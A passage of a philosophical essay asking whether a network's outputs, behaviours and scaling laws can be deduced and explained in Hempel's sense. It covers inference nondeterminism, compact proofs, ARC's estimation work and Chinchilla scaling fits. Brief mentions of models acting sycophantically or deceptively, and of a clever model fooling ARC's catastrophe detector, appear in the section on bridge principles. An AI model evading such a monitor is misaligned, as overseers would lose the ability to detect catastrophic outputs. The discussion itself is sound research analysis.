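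Thinking Machines found that the order of addition varies because a server handles several users' requests together, in a batch, and the software divides up the sums differently for batches of different sizes. Many people had assumed that it varies because the cores of a graphics processor (GPU) work in parallel and finish in an unpredictable sequence, but repeating the same matrix multiplication on the same data gives results that are identical to the last bit. The server would also return identical answers if it were given the same set of requests, but users can't see what others are asking. When the researchers replaced the relevant routines with ones that add in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how a widely used program for running language models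 adopted the same approach.

The output also depends on the hardware. Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, showed that changing the batch size, the number of GPUs or the GPU version can alter answers considerably, even when the program always takes the most probable token. Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, traced the differences between types of GPU to two causes. The software selects different routines for each type, which add numbers in different orders, and some of the chips' specialised units do arithmetic in ways that differ and are undocumented. They wrote routines that avoid those units and make the order of addition depend only on the dimensions of the matrices. In seven test cases, three types of Nvidia GPU then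 gave results identical to the last bit. An earlier method, which used higher precision to keep rounding errors small, did not make all three match in any of the seven cases. The new routines cover the layers that do most of the arithmetic, but not every operation in the model.

Cooper and colleagues write that reproducibility for those layers now rests on "a single premise, that each GPU implements IEEE-754 FP32 arithmetic correctly". IEEE-754 is the published standard for how computers round. The XOR derivation needed almost exactly this premise as its law, and the standard defines "correctly" without referring to the answer the network should give.

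So a deterministic law may still apply even though the answers vary, because "these weights and this prompt" is an incomplete statement of the conditions, much as the burst tyre is an incomplete explanation of the car accident. A missing condition can be as ordinary as the date. Cooper and colleagues noticed that the template for one Llama model inserts the current date into the prompt. When a set of test runs continued past midnight, the prompt changed, and the resulting differences, of up to 37.6%, looked like an effect of the hardware.

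The experiments do constrain the account that Erasmus and colleagues give. Working through the Feynman prompt with exact arithmetic would produce a single answer, which could not match all 80 answers. The deduction has to round as the machine does and perform the operations in the same order. This makes no difference for the XOR network, because computers represent small whole numbers exactly.

### Does the deduction unify anything?

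Yunus Prasetya accepts that the calculation is a DN explanation. But he objects in *ANNs and Unifying Explanations* (2022) that complexity does matter under a different account of explanation, Philip Kitcher's unificationism. Kitcher argues in *Explanatory Unification and the Causal Structure of the World* (1989) that science advances understanding by deriving descriptions of many phenomena from the same few patterns of argument, so that we have to accept fewer types of fact without explanation.

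A pattern starts with sentences in which letters replace some of the terms, such as "Organisms homozygous for A develop P". Filling instructions specify what may replace each letter (for A, the name of a form of a gene), and a classification specifies which sentences are premises and which are conclusions. A set of patterns unifies our beliefs better the more conclusions it yields, the fewer patterns it needs, and the stricter its filling instructions are. Without strict instructions, one could "unify" everything with a pattern such as "P; if P then Q; therefore Q". Newton's mechanics meets all three criteria well. The letters in its patterns stand for masses, positions, velocities and forces, and the same few laws yield the orbits of planets, the paths of projectiles and the tides. Unificationism also suggests what is wrong with the hexed salt explanation, since a pattern for table salt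 already covers the hexed samples and a separate pattern for them adds nothing.

Prasetya then applies this standard to the mammogram classifier. The filling instructions are strict, since only numbers that represent pixels may replace the letters. But the conclusions all concern the density of breast tissue, and each of the network's many weights counts as a premise. He dismisses joining the weights into a single premise as a trick. He concludes that the classifier provides no unifying explanation unless somebody finds a smaller set of principles from which the weights follow.

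Erasmus and Brunet (2022), in *Interpretability and Unification*, reply that an explanation that unifies little is still an explanation. In their view, unification is a standard for whole theories, whereas Hempel's conditions apply to single arguments. They also find some unity in AI research, such as gradient descent's use across many different systems and the ResNet-18 architecture's ability to sort images into over 1,000 categories.

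The first part of this reply gives up much of what makes unificationism attractive. For Kitcher, an argument explains if it belongs to the set that best unifies our beliefs, which lets him exclude derivations that satisfy Hempel's conditions but explain nothing. If an argument from a less unifying set also explains, the hexed salt argument may count as an explanation again. As for the unity of AI research, gradient descent could help explain how a network came to have its weights, but not why those weights give this output for this image.

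A better reply for them is to treat weights as Prasetya treats masses in astronomy. An astronomer needs the masses of the sun and the planets, but Prasetya counts them as values that replace letters, not as extra Newtonian premises. The forward pass of a simple network then repeats a single pattern, in which each layer turns x into φ(Wx + b), and W and b are letters to fill in. The same pattern applies to text and mammograms. Even if there are millions of weights, they are all facts of one type, and Kitcher wanted to reduce the number of types.

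This reply answers the complaint about the number of premises and widens the range of conclusions, but it makes the pattern much less strict. With enough units and suitable weights, networks can approximate almost any function, so the same pattern would have fitted any grade the classifier gave. An astronomer has far less freedom, because the law of gravitation fixes the forces once the masses and positions are given. Part of Prasetya's objection therefore remains: the pattern explains little about any one network until somebody explains why it has those weights, and the forward pass cannot explain that.

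### Relevance and direction

A calculation from the weights can therefore meet Hempel and Oppenheim's requirements for an explanation, provided that its law concerns how machines execute programs and its initial conditions include everything that affects the rounding. To that extent, Erasmus and his co-authors are right about single outputs, though they misidentify the law. But meeting these requirements is not sufficient for explanation, and the XOR network provides close analogues of the standard counterexamples.

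For the input (1,0), the unit h2 returns zero, so the output is 1 whatever the weight on h2 is. The full calculation still includes that weight, −2, although it makes no difference. Erasmus and colleagues grant, in discussing hexed salt, that irrelevant premises can make an explanation markedly worse, but they say that the complexity of an accurate network is not irrelevant in that way. But some of that complexity can be irrelevant to a single output. A ResNet-18 also uses ReLU, but it applies the same weights at every position in an image, so a zero from one unit does not make any weight irrelevant. However, a weight makes no difference to a mammogram's grade if every unit whose output it multiplies returns zero for that mammogram. A deduction that left such weights unspecified would be just as valid, and it would show which weights mattered.

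The flagpole has a counterpart too. Suppose we know that both inputs are 0 or 1, that x1 is 1, and that the machine returned 0. From the weights and the law about machines, we can deduce that x2 is 1. This argument meets the four conditions as well as the forward calculation does, but the output does not explain the input. Erasmus and his co-authors acknowledge that the models they use face problems of irrelevance and direction, and that an account based on causes might solve them. They decline to build such an account into their definition of explainability, because they think that it brings in pragmatic standards. (Páez denies that the mathematical steps of a forward pass are causes at all.)

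Both sides agree that reading a list of weights gives nobody an understanding of the classifier. Páez prefers the term "understandable AI" to "explainable AI". He draws on philosophers who equate understanding with the ability to tell what would have happened if things had been different. By that test, someone who has seen that h1 counts the ones and h2 detects a pair understands the XOR network, because they can say without calculating what would happen if either input changed. Someone with the weights of the mammogram classifier can find this out only by changing the image and running the whole calculation again. A deduction from the weights also applies only to one image, while a radiologist who asks why the system graded that image as "dense" probably wants to know which features of the tissue made the difference and whether they would make the same difference in the next patient's image.

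## Can general claims about a model's behaviour be deduced from its weights?

The radiologist is asking a general question about behaviour, whether the classifier grades all or nearly all images with a certain feature as dense. The weights fix the output for every possible input, so the answer may be deducible from them. The deduction takes a few lines for a very small network, but it soon becomes too long to carry out as networks get larger, and researchers have to accept a weaker conclusion or do without proof. They also need a premise that connects the weights with the words people use to describe behaviour, such as "dense" or "deceptive".

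### A claim about every input

The XOR network returns y = ReLU(x1 + x2) − 2 × ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1). The general claim is that, if each input is 0 or 1, the network returns 1 when exactly one input is 1, and 0 otherwise. The four outputs already calculated prove this. A different proof uses the fact that the output depends only on the sum of the inputs, s = x1 + x2:

1. If s is below 0, both hidden units return 0, so y = 0.
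2. If s is from 0 to 1, h1 returns s and h2 returns 0, so y = s.
3. If s is above 1, h1 returns s and h2 returns s − 1, so y = s − 2(s − 1) = 2 − s.

So y is 1 only when s is 1, and y is 0 when s is 0 or 2. If each input is 0 or 1, then s is 1 exactly when only one of them is 1, which proves the claim. The argument also applies to inputs other than 0 and 1. For example, the network returns 1 for the input pair (0.5, 0.5), although neither number is 1. Anyone making a claim about "all inputs" therefore has to specify which inputs are included.

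With two inputs, this proof saves no work. It does save work for a network that has 20 inputs and returns ReLU(s) − 2 × ReLU(s − 1) + ReLU(s − 2), where s is the sum of the inputs. If every input is 0 or 1, the network returns 1 when exactly one input is 1, and 0 otherwise. A table of its outputs would have 1,048,576 rows, but the argument from the sum needs only one more case than before.

The theorem, together with the premise that a working computer returns what its program's rules yield, entails what a particular machine will do on every such input. That makes the claim a derived law in Hempel and Oppenheim's sense, like Galileo's law of free fall. It is less clear when deriving a regularity also explains it. Hempel and Oppenheim could not rule out "explaining" Kepler's laws by deducing them from a premise that combines them with Boyle's law of gases. The table with a million rows raises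 a similar doubt, because it entails the generalisation only by listing all its instances.

### Two networks with the same behaviour

Another network computes "exclusive or" in a different way:

y = ReLU(x1 − x2) + ReLU(x2 − x1)

At most one of the two terms is above zero, and their sum is the distance between x1 and x2. If the inputs are 0 or 1, the distance is 1 when they differ and 0 when they match. This network computes a difference, while the earlier one counts the ones and returns 0 if there are two. Swapping or rescaling hidden units cannot turn one network into the other, because their outputs differ on some inputs other than 0 and 1. For (0.5, 0.5), the counting network returns 1 and the difference network returns 0.

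Philosophers call this multiple realisation, and it matters to the theory of reduction. In *The Structure of Science* (1961), Ernest Nagel extended the deductive model of explanation from single facts to whole theories. On his account, a theory reduces to a more basic one if its laws follow from the more basic theory's laws. The word "temperature" occurs in thermodynamics but not in mechanics, so deducing thermodynamic laws from mechanics requires a bridge principle, for instance that the temperature of an ideal gas is proportional to the average kinetic energy of its molecules.

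Jerry Fodor objected in *Special Sciences* (1974) that most sciences have no such neat connections. Economists have laws about money, but money can be coins, paper or shells. A physical description of everything that counts as money would be a long list of things with nothing physical in common, and Fodor denied that a statement about such a list could be a law.

"Computes exclusive or" is like "money" in this respect, because networks with different weights can compute it. No bridge principle of the form "a network computes exclusive or if and only if its weights are W" is therefore true. But deducing that the counting network computes exclusive or requires only the "if" half, that any network with these weights does so, and the proof above establishes that. Multiple realisation therefore doesn't prevent us from deriving a network's behaviour from its own weights, though networks with different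 weights need separate proofs. If a hundred networks learn exclusive or from the same examples, a hundred proofs will show that each one computes it but won't explain why they all do.

### What counts as deception or sycophancy?

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, say that a network's properties supervene on low-level facts such as its weights, which means that two networks cannot differ in behaviour without differing in these facts. But they add that it isn't obvious how to get from the low-level facts to a high-level understanding.

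A model's weights entail how probable each token is after each prompt. To deduce from this whether the model is sycophantic, meaning that it tends to tell users what they want to hear, we also need a premise such as "a model is sycophantic if it withdraws correct answers when users object to them". This premise could be a definition, a law or a judgement.

If it is a definition, it is true by convention, and the deduction can proceed once someone specifies which strings of tokens count as correct answers, objections and withdrawals. The conclusion then covers only the behaviour so defined. Under this definition, a model that stands by its answers but praises every user's bad poetry would not be sycophantic.

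Physicists discovered the link between temperature and kinetic energy empirically, and they could test it because they already had thermometers. A comparable law for language models might be that a certain pattern of activations occurs exactly when a model is flattering someone. Researchers already label patterns inside models in roughly this way. They train a second network to imitate part of the model with far fewer units active at a time, and software labels each unit by summarising the texts that activate it.

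Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, found that these labels can change when the meaning of a text does not. In their example, the most active units for a sentence about growing a pathogen have labels related to pathogens. After a slight rewording, the most active units have labels related to workplace culture, because "culture" has both senses. They also compared the 20 most active units before and after an attack that replaced one word with a synonym. In the worst case, an imitation of the small model GPT-2, the two lists shared only eight or nine units in the layer with the least overlap. The model may be partly responsible, since its predicted next token changed for 21% of these small rewordings. Either way, premises that link a unit's activity to a topic are open to empirical refutation, as laws should be, and some current ones fail.

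Deception is harder to define, because people usually call a false statement deceptive only if the speaker believes otherwise. A bridge principle would have to specify which computations count as a model's beliefs. Two people could know every activation and still disagree about whether a true but misleading answer was deceptive. If they settle such questions case by case, they have no general premise from which to deduce whether outputs they haven't judged are deceptive.

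One way around this is to automate the judgement. *Competing with sampling*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which does theoretical research on AI safety, describes a "catastrophe detector". This is a system of AI models that investigates another model's output and returns 1 if it judges the output catastrophic and 0 if it doesn't. The detector is a mathematical function, so there is an exact answer to how often it returns 1. But ARC acknowledges that a sufficiently clever model might fool it. A proof that the detector never returns 1 would therefore show only that the model produces nothing the detector recognises as a catastrophe, and someone would still have to judge whether the detector is right.

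For a trait like sycophancy, the bridge principle will probably be a definition that people adopt because it agrees with their judgements about clear cases. An experiment can't refute it, but people can reject it if it misclassifies those cases.

### Compact proofs for a small transformer

Bridge principles cause little trouble when a task has exact right answers. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to return the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. An output is correct, by definition, if it equals the largest input. Each model has a different random seed and a single layer with one attention head, a component that takes a weighted average of information about the numbers in the sequence.

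On average, the models answer 99.92% of the 16,777,216 possible sequences correctly. A typical model therefore doesn't always return the largest number, so the claim to prove is that it does so for at least a certain proportion of sequences. Like the statistical law in an IS explanation, a proven minimum of 95% makes a correct answer to the next random sequence highly probable but doesn't entail it.

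Gross and colleagues first worked out how one of the models does the task, then confirmed that the others do it the same way. The attention head gives each number about 3.4 times as much weight as a number one smaller. In the sequence 9, 12, 10, 11, for example, 12 receives about 71% of the weight. The head then raises each number's score roughly in proportion to its weight, so 12 gets the highest score.

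Their proofs have two parts. The first is a theorem that, for any model with this architecture, a certain calculation on the weights gives a number no greater than the model's accuracy. The second is the calculation itself, carried out for a particular model, which gives a guaranteed minimum for that model's accuracy. This has the form of a DN explanation, with the theorem as the general premise and the weights as particular conditions, though a claim about actual runs would still need the premise about computers. They compared 102 versions of the calculation and measured the length of each proof by the number of arithmetic operations it takes. The table gives averages over all 151 models.

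| Proof | Operations (approximate) | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Cubic | 34 million | 95.31% |
| Subcubic, with correction | 2 million | 70.2% |
| Subcubic, without correction | 2 million | 34.9% |

The brute-force proof runs the model on every sequence. The cubic proof considers only sequences with at most three different numbers, and the number of operations it needs grows with the cube of the number of possible inputs at each position. These sequences are enough because the head takes an average, so a mixture of smaller numbers cannot push the model towards a wrong answer more than the number among them with the strongest effect would if it replaced the others. The cubic proof takes about four million times fewer operations than brute force, and the accuracy it guarantees is less than five percentage points lower.

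The subcubic proofs save more work by examining parts of the model separately and assuming the worst case for each. But these worst cases may be impossible at the same time. Suppose one part adds 0 to the correct answer's score when the last number is even and 10 when it is odd, while another part does the reverse. The total is always 10, but adding the two minimums gives 0. The correction in the table reduces this error by moving the average effect of the shared number from one part to the other before taking the minimums, which gives the full 10 in this example.

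The same problem limits the method more generally. The attention head's preference for larger numbers comes from multiplying several matrices, each of which can be replaced by a simple approximation plus a small error that looks like noise. In practice, the combined error is small. But Gross and colleagues could not prove this without multiplying out the full matrices, and assuming the worst case at each step made the possible error so large that the guarantee was worthless. With proofs of the same length, they could guarantee higher accuracy for models that the simple approximation fitted more closely.

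All these proofs are valid deductions from the same weights, and Hempel and Oppenheim's conditions give no reason to prefer one to another. Gross and colleagues distinguish them because a shorter proof needs more knowledge of the mechanism. They count the numbers someone would still have to find by observation after accepting the structure a proof assumes. The count is about a billion for the brute-force proof and 16,000 for the cubic one. This offers a way to distinguish explaining a regularity from listing its instances, but brevity alone isn't enough for an explanation. Ayonrinde and Jaburi, who also connect understanding with compression, point out that a zip file isn't obviously easier to understand than the original. Gross and colleagues also report that they learned nothing qualitatively new about the models from the proofs.

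### Why exhaustive proof fails at scale

Checking every input is infeasible for a full-sized language model, because with 50,000 possible tokens there are about 10⁹⁴ prompts of 20 tokens. A proof can cover many inputs at once, as the XOR proof did by dividing the values of s into three ranges. Within each range, the same hidden units return zero, so the network reduces to a linear formula. But each additional unit can double the number of patterns of zeros, so 50 units allow up to 2⁵⁰ patterns, or about a thousand trillion.

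Even a method that avoids going through the patterns is unlikely to be fast for every ReLU network. In their 2017 paper on the verification program Reluplex, Guy Katz and colleagues proved that it is NP-complete to decide whether any input within given limits produces an output within given limits. This means that the problem is as hard as a large class of problems whose solutions are easy to check but, as far as anyone knows, can take exponentially long to find. Checking a universal claim such as "the output never exceeds 5" is a problem of this kind, because the claim is true if no input produces an output above 5.

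The proof turns a logical puzzle into a network. Suppose a, b and c are each 0 (false) or 1 (true), and one condition in the puzzle is "a or b or not c". This condition fails only when c is true and a and b are false. In that case the expression 1 − ReLU(c − a − b) is 0, and in every other case it is 1. A network can compute one such expression for each condition and add the results. With 100 conditions, the output reaches 100 only if some choice of true and false satisfies all of them. A fast way to decide whether a ReLU network's output can reach a given value would therefore also be a fast way to solve every such puzzle, which most computer scientists think is impossible.

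This result is about the worst case. Networks trained in practice may still have a structure that makes proofs shorter, as the transformers studied by Gross and colleagues did. But those transformers had a single layer and none of the ReLU-type units that make up much of an ordinary language model.

Ladner and Althoff have since applied formal verification to language models, for a narrower type of claim. They take a sentence and every version of it that synonyms can produce, enclose the resulting activations in a continuous region, and compute a limit on how much an imitation network can differ from the model within that region. For GPT-2, the gap is substantial and grows in later layers. Training an imitation with this test in mind reduced the proven limit by about 90% in one layer, but even then they could guarantee for only two or three of the 20 most active units that they would stay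 among the most active. Their method also treats each layer separately, because the verification programs cannot yet follow the region through a whole model. The guarantees therefore apply only to one layer and to inputs close to one sentence, which falls far short of covering everything the model does.

### Estimates that reason from the weights without proof

ARC wants to reason from the weights without requiring certainty. Suppose its detector reports a catastrophe only if three conditions all hold, each holds for one input in a million, and the structure of the network indicates they are independent. The probability of a catastrophe is then about 10⁻¹⁸. Finding this only by running the model on random inputs would take about 10¹⁸ inputs, whereas estimating the probability of each condition separately takes about three million in total.

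The XOR network can show how such an estimate works in a network. Suppose that each input is 0 or 1 with equal probability, independently of the other. The average output is then 0.5. It is possible to estimate this without running the network on any input:

1. The sum s has a mean of 1 and a variance of 0.5.
2. Assume that s follows a bell curve with this mean and variance. Then ReLU(s) has an average of 1.025 and ReLU(s − 1) an average of 0.282.
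3. The estimated average output is 1.025 − 2 × 0.282 = 0.461.

The error comes from the second step, which assumes that s follows a bell curve even though s takes only three values. The assumption is much more accurate in a wide network with random weights, where each unit sums many nearly independent numbers. More careful versions of the method also measure how far the activations depart from a bell curve, using statistics called cumulants that are updated layer by layer.

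ARC calls such estimates "deductive" to distinguish them from inductive inference from a sample, but they are not deductions in Hempel's sense, because the bell curve is a working assumption that further evidence can overturn. If the three conditions for a catastrophe are found to be correlated, the estimate of 10⁻¹⁸ has to change, even though everything already known about each condition is still true. The estimates are closer to Hempel's IS explanations, except that their uncertainty is about the result of a calculation rather than chance in the world.

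In 2025, ARC reported estimates of this kind for several simpler mathematical problems, such as the probability that a random direction lies on the positive side of many random planes, along with early results for networks with random weights. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) gave a proof and full experiments for these networks in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*. (An MLP, or multilayer perceptron, is a network of plain layers like the XOR network.) For the same order of error, their best method is faster than sampling by a factor equal to the network's width. The proof assumes a fixed number of layers, a small enough error and polynomial activation functions. ReLU is not a polynomial, but experiments with ReLU networks gave consistent results. For networks with four hidden layers of 256 units, the method sometimes needed less than a hundredth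 of the arithmetic that sampling did.

The proof concerns the average error over random choices of weights, so it does not guarantee the estimate for any one network. The method does especially well with rare events, which matter most for safety. Running N samples would usually produce no examples of an event whose probability is a hundred times smaller than 1/N. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reports that, with about the same amount of arithmetic, the method sometimes estimated such probabilities to within 30%.

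All this applies to untrained networks. Training creates specific dependencies between units, and the method would need a way to determine which of them to track. AIcrowd, which is running a contest with ARC to improve the estimates, calls extending them to trained networks "remarkably hard" and says the present methods break down as random networks get deeper.

ARC's *AlgZoo* (2026) shows that deducing behaviour from weights becomes difficult even for very small networks. It is a collection of tiny trained networks, some of which find the position of the second-largest number in a list. For a network with 10 weights and a list of two numbers, ARC checked each of the six regions in which the output follows a single linear formula and derived an error rate of about 1 in 13,000, very close to the measured rate. ARC believes that it more or less understands a network with 32 weights that handles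 three numbers. For a network with 432 weights that handles ten numbers and is right 95.3% of the time, researchers worked out what several of the 16 hidden units do. One, for example, roughly holds the largest number that came before the latest one. But most of the other units had too many connections to disentangle, and the researchers could not use what they knew to estimate the network's accuracy as well as sampling does.

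ARC also has a standard for full understanding that, unlike Hempel's conditions, penalises length. It adds up, in bits, every check in an explanation whose result was not expected from the network's structure, plus whatever remains surprising afterwards. An explanation is complete if the total is no more than the amount of selection that training put into the weights. The explanation of the 10-weight network totals about 40 bits, which ARC thinks is plausibly low enough. Checking a deep network region by region would take far more bits than its weights contain, so it would fail this standard even if every step were correct.

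For larger networks, ARC doesn't expect people to find or even follow the explanations. It conjectures that every network has an explanation, roughly no longer than the list of its weights, that would let an algorithm estimate the network's average behaviour at least as well as sampling does. To stop the explanation from simply stating the answer, ARC requires it to work for many randomly chosen questions about the network. One proposal is to build the explanation during training and update it whenever the weights change. David Matolcsi, who worked at ARC for a little over a year, explains in his posts *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* why he became sceptical. One difficulty he discusses is that an explanation of limited size cannot cover everything a model does, and nobody knows how an algorithm should choose which parts to explain.

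## Does deep learning have laws that could serve as premises?

Every deduction so far has started from one network's weights, and its only empirical law has been about how computers execute programs. If deep learning had laws of its own, one could derive facts about a network from how its designers trained it, without looking at the weights. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) collect several regularities that researchers already treat as laws, and expect them to grow into a theory they call "learning mechanics". Whether these regularities could serve as the law in a DN explanation depends partly on how strictly "law" is defined.

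### How strict is the standard?

A law has to support claims about cases nobody has observed. A curve fitted to the results of 400 training runs is therefore a law only if it also holds for network sizes and amounts of data that nobody has tried.

Hempel and Oppenheim took deterministic laws to have no exceptions. Few generalisations outside fundamental physics meet that standard, so many philosophers also accept ceteris paribus laws, which hold "other things being equal". For example, the price of wheat rises after a bad harvest, other things being equal, and a government price cap that prevents the rise doesn't refute this. But if "other things being equal" just means "except when the price doesn't rise", the law is empty because nothing could refute it. To avoid this, people must be able to check the conditions without relying on whether the predicted result occurred.

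Other laws hold only within limits. According to Hooke's law, a spring stretches in proportion to its load, but this fails once the load is heavy enough to deform the spring permanently. The constant of proportionality also differs from spring to spring. The philosopher James Woodward argues that a generalisation of this kind can still explain things if it would remain true under some range of changes to the load. On this view, a generalisation can be more or less law-like. A deduction from such a generalisation needs an extra premise that the case lies within its limits.

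### A scaling law and one predicted loss

Scaling laws relate a network's loss to its size and the amount of training data. For a language model, the loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A loss of 2 corresponds to a typical probability of e⁻² ≈ 0.14.

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models and fitted this formula to their final losses:

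L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

Here N is the number of weights and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that even an ideal predictor would have, because text is partly unpredictable. The term A/N^a is the extra loss due to the network's limited size, and B/D^b is the extra loss due to limited training. The researchers then trained a model called Chinchilla, with 70 billion weights, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Their constants give its loss as follows:

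1. A/N^a = 406.4 / (7 × 10¹⁰)^0.3392 = 0.0852
2. B/D^b = 410.7 / (1.4 × 10¹²)^0.2849 = 0.1423
3. L = 1.6934 + 0.0852 + 0.1423 = 1.9209

This has the form of a DN explanation, with the formula as the law and N and D as the particular conditions. But the constants turned out to be wrong. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) reconstructed much of the data from the positions and colours of the dots in a published figure and refitted the formula to 240 points. The table applies both sets of constants to Chinchilla.

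| Fit | E | Size term | Data term | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues | 1.6934 | 0.0852 | 0.1423 | 1.9209 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 1.8172 | 0.0815 | 0.0752 | 1.9739 |

Hoffmann's team later confirmed that the original fitting program had stopped before it reached the best fit. They had also rounded the exponent b from 0.2849 to 0.28 in the main text of their paper. This rounding alone inflates the data term by about 13% for a dataset of 100 billion tokens.

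The predicted losses differ by only 0.05, but the two fits imply different ways to divide a compute budget between network size and data. Training takes roughly 6ND arithmetic operations, so with a fixed budget a 1% larger network must be trained on about 1% less data. The split is best when this exchange leaves the loss unchanged, which happens when a × A/N^a equals b × B/D^b. For Chinchilla, the new constants give 0.0283 and 0.0275, so its 20 tokens per weight are close to the optimum. The original constants give 0.0289 and 0.0405, so under them a smaller network with more data would have done better. Besiroglu and colleagues put the optimum under those constants at about 70 tokens per weight. Hoffmann's team had also estimated the best split by two other methods, and both agree with the new fit.

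Hempel and Oppenheim's truth condition rules out the first derivation, even though the formula seemed to fit well in 2022. The second does better, but its constants are also uncertain. The standard error of B is 1,293 on an estimate of 2,085. Hoffmann's team also gave far too narrow a range, 0.454 to 0.455, for the exponent that governs how the best network size grows with the budget. Besiroglu and colleagues calculate that an interval this narrow would have required about 600,000 training runs. A separate reconstruction in *Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures* (2026) gives an interval more than forty times wider, centred on about 0.50, which supports the original work's main practical conclusion that network size and data should grow at the same rate.

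### The conditions behind the curve

The constants also depend on the training data and the type of model. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) gives a fit for C4, a collection of web pages, in which E is about 1.87 and both exponents, constrained to be equal, are 0.353. According to *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025), the formula also fits diffusion models, which fill in a whole passage over several rounds instead of writing one token at a time. Model size and data should again grow at the same rate, but the best allocation of a given compute budget uses a smaller model and 2.2 to 6.7 times more data than the Chinchilla results imply. Like Hooke's law, the formula has a form that applies widely and constants that have to be measured for each case. With the constants filled in, it refers to a particular dataset, so Hempel and Oppenheim could accept it only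 as a derived law.

The scaling law is also a ceteris paribus law, because it holds only when the networks are well tuned. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, trained language models with between 4 million and 268 million weights, and varied how many combinations of hyperparameters they tried at each size. When they kept the best of 4 or 16 combinations, they could not fit a reliable scaling law. With 64 the law was visible but imprecise, and with 256 it was accurate. The formula therefore describes the lowest loss that networks of a given size can reach, and a badly tuned run doesn't refute it. Researchers can check the tuning at a single size from how the losses of randomly chosen combinations are spread near the best one, so the condition isn't empty. Tuning also gets easier as networks grow. The share of random combinations that came within 0.1 bits per character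 of the best loss rose from 7.9% for the smallest models to 28.1% for models with 134 million weights.

Unstated conditions can make two laws appear to conflict. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues concluded that the best network size grows as the 0.73 power of training compute, whereas Hoffmann's exponent was about 0.5. Later researchers traced the difference to choices such as which weights to count and whether to adjust hyperparameters to network size.

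It is less clear how far the formula extends beyond the fitted runs. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) reports that the formula fits the Chinchilla data well as a whole, but that when it is fitted only to runs that used less compute, its predictions for the runs that used more get worse as the gap in compute widens. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) took four published sets of training runs and searched for other constants that fit each set at least as well as those found by the standard method. They then extended all the curves to 300 times the largest training budget. The most pessimistic curves required between 14 and 146 times as much compute as the most optimistic ones to reach the same loss.

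Some of this disagreement comes from poor fitting, since the standard method's fitting error was between 2% and 180% above the smallest possible. But better fitting does not always remove it. In an example with artificial data, two fits within 1% of the best possible error still disagreed by a factor of 75. These two were the extremes among acceptable fits, and a typical pair would be closer. Even so, the data behind a scaling law can be compatible with a wide range of claims about much larger networks, which are the claims companies most want to make.

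### Can anyone derive the exponents?

Kepler's laws were also formulas fitted to data until Newton derived them, and a derivation of the exponents would do much to settle whether scaling laws are more than good fits. Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, attempt this for the amount of data, in cases where the network is large enough not to limit performance. The argument has four steps:

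1. The more preceding tokens one knows, the less uncertain the next one is. Beyond the uncertainty that never goes away, the uncertainty with n known tokens falls as n^−γ.
2. Tokens that are further apart are less correlated. At a distance of n tokens, the strength of the correlation falls as n^−β.
3. In a sample of P tokens, random noise in a measured correlation is about 1/√P. The training data therefore reveal correlations only up to the distance at which n^−β equals 1/√P, which is n = P^(1/(2β)).
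4. If the network makes good use of all the context up to that distance, and none beyond it, its avoidable loss falls as P^(−γ/(2β)).

The exponent thus depends on only two properties of the text. For TinyStories, a collection of simple machine-written stories, γ is 0.325 and β is 0.88, so the predicted exponent is 0.325 / 1.76 = 0.185. Ten times more data should extend the usable context by a factor of 3.7 and cut the avoidable loss by about 35%. For a set of Wikipedia articles, the predicted exponent is 0.141. Cagnetta and colleagues trained small transformers on different amounts of each text, and the measured exponents mostly agreed with the predictions within the margins of error. The learning curves for different context lengths also fell on roughly the same line after rescaling, as the theory implies.

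The derivation relies on one premise about networks, that they quickly learn to use whatever context the data make usable. Cagnetta and colleagues support this premise with measurements but do not derive it, and they expect it to fail for shallow networks. Their experiments covered usable contexts of only a few tens of tokens, whereas commercial models train on trillions of tokens and can take in more than 100,000 at once. The theory does not give the constants E and B or cover the size of the network. Simon and colleagues count the theory as progress but write that no framework can yet reliably predict the exponents in advance across realistic settings.

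Some related work concerns where scaling laws should stop holding. *A Solvable Model of Neural Scaling Laws* (Maloney et al., 2022) solves a simplified model in which power laws in the data produce power laws in the loss, and the loss stops improving where the data's power law ends.

### From loss to particular abilities

People who use a language model care about what it can do, and its loss is only a rough guide to that. Chinchilla took as much computing power to train as an earlier model, Gopher, which was four times larger and was trained on about a quarter as much data. By the corrected formula, Gopher's loss should be about 2.0, slightly above Chinchilla's 1.97. On a test of exam-style questions in 57 subjects, Chinchilla scored 67.6% and Gopher 60.0%. Chinchilla did better in 51 subjects and worse in four, including formal logic and econometrics. N, D and the constants do not distinguish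 those four subjects from the others.

*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) examined how performance on 46 tasks from an earlier study changed as the loss fell. Performance improved along a smooth, predictable curve in 18 of them (39%). In the rest, it got worse, rose and fell, jumped suddenly, varied too much to fit a curve, or showed no trend. Results on a test of common-sense questions followed a clean curve in one study but an irregular one in another, which differed in details such as the number of answer choices. In one comparison, which of two training datasets looked better depended on the text used to measure the loss. Lourie, Hu and Cho note that they used data from only two projects and that better methods may reveal more order. As things stand, though, "performance improves predictably as the loss falls" is false as a general premise.

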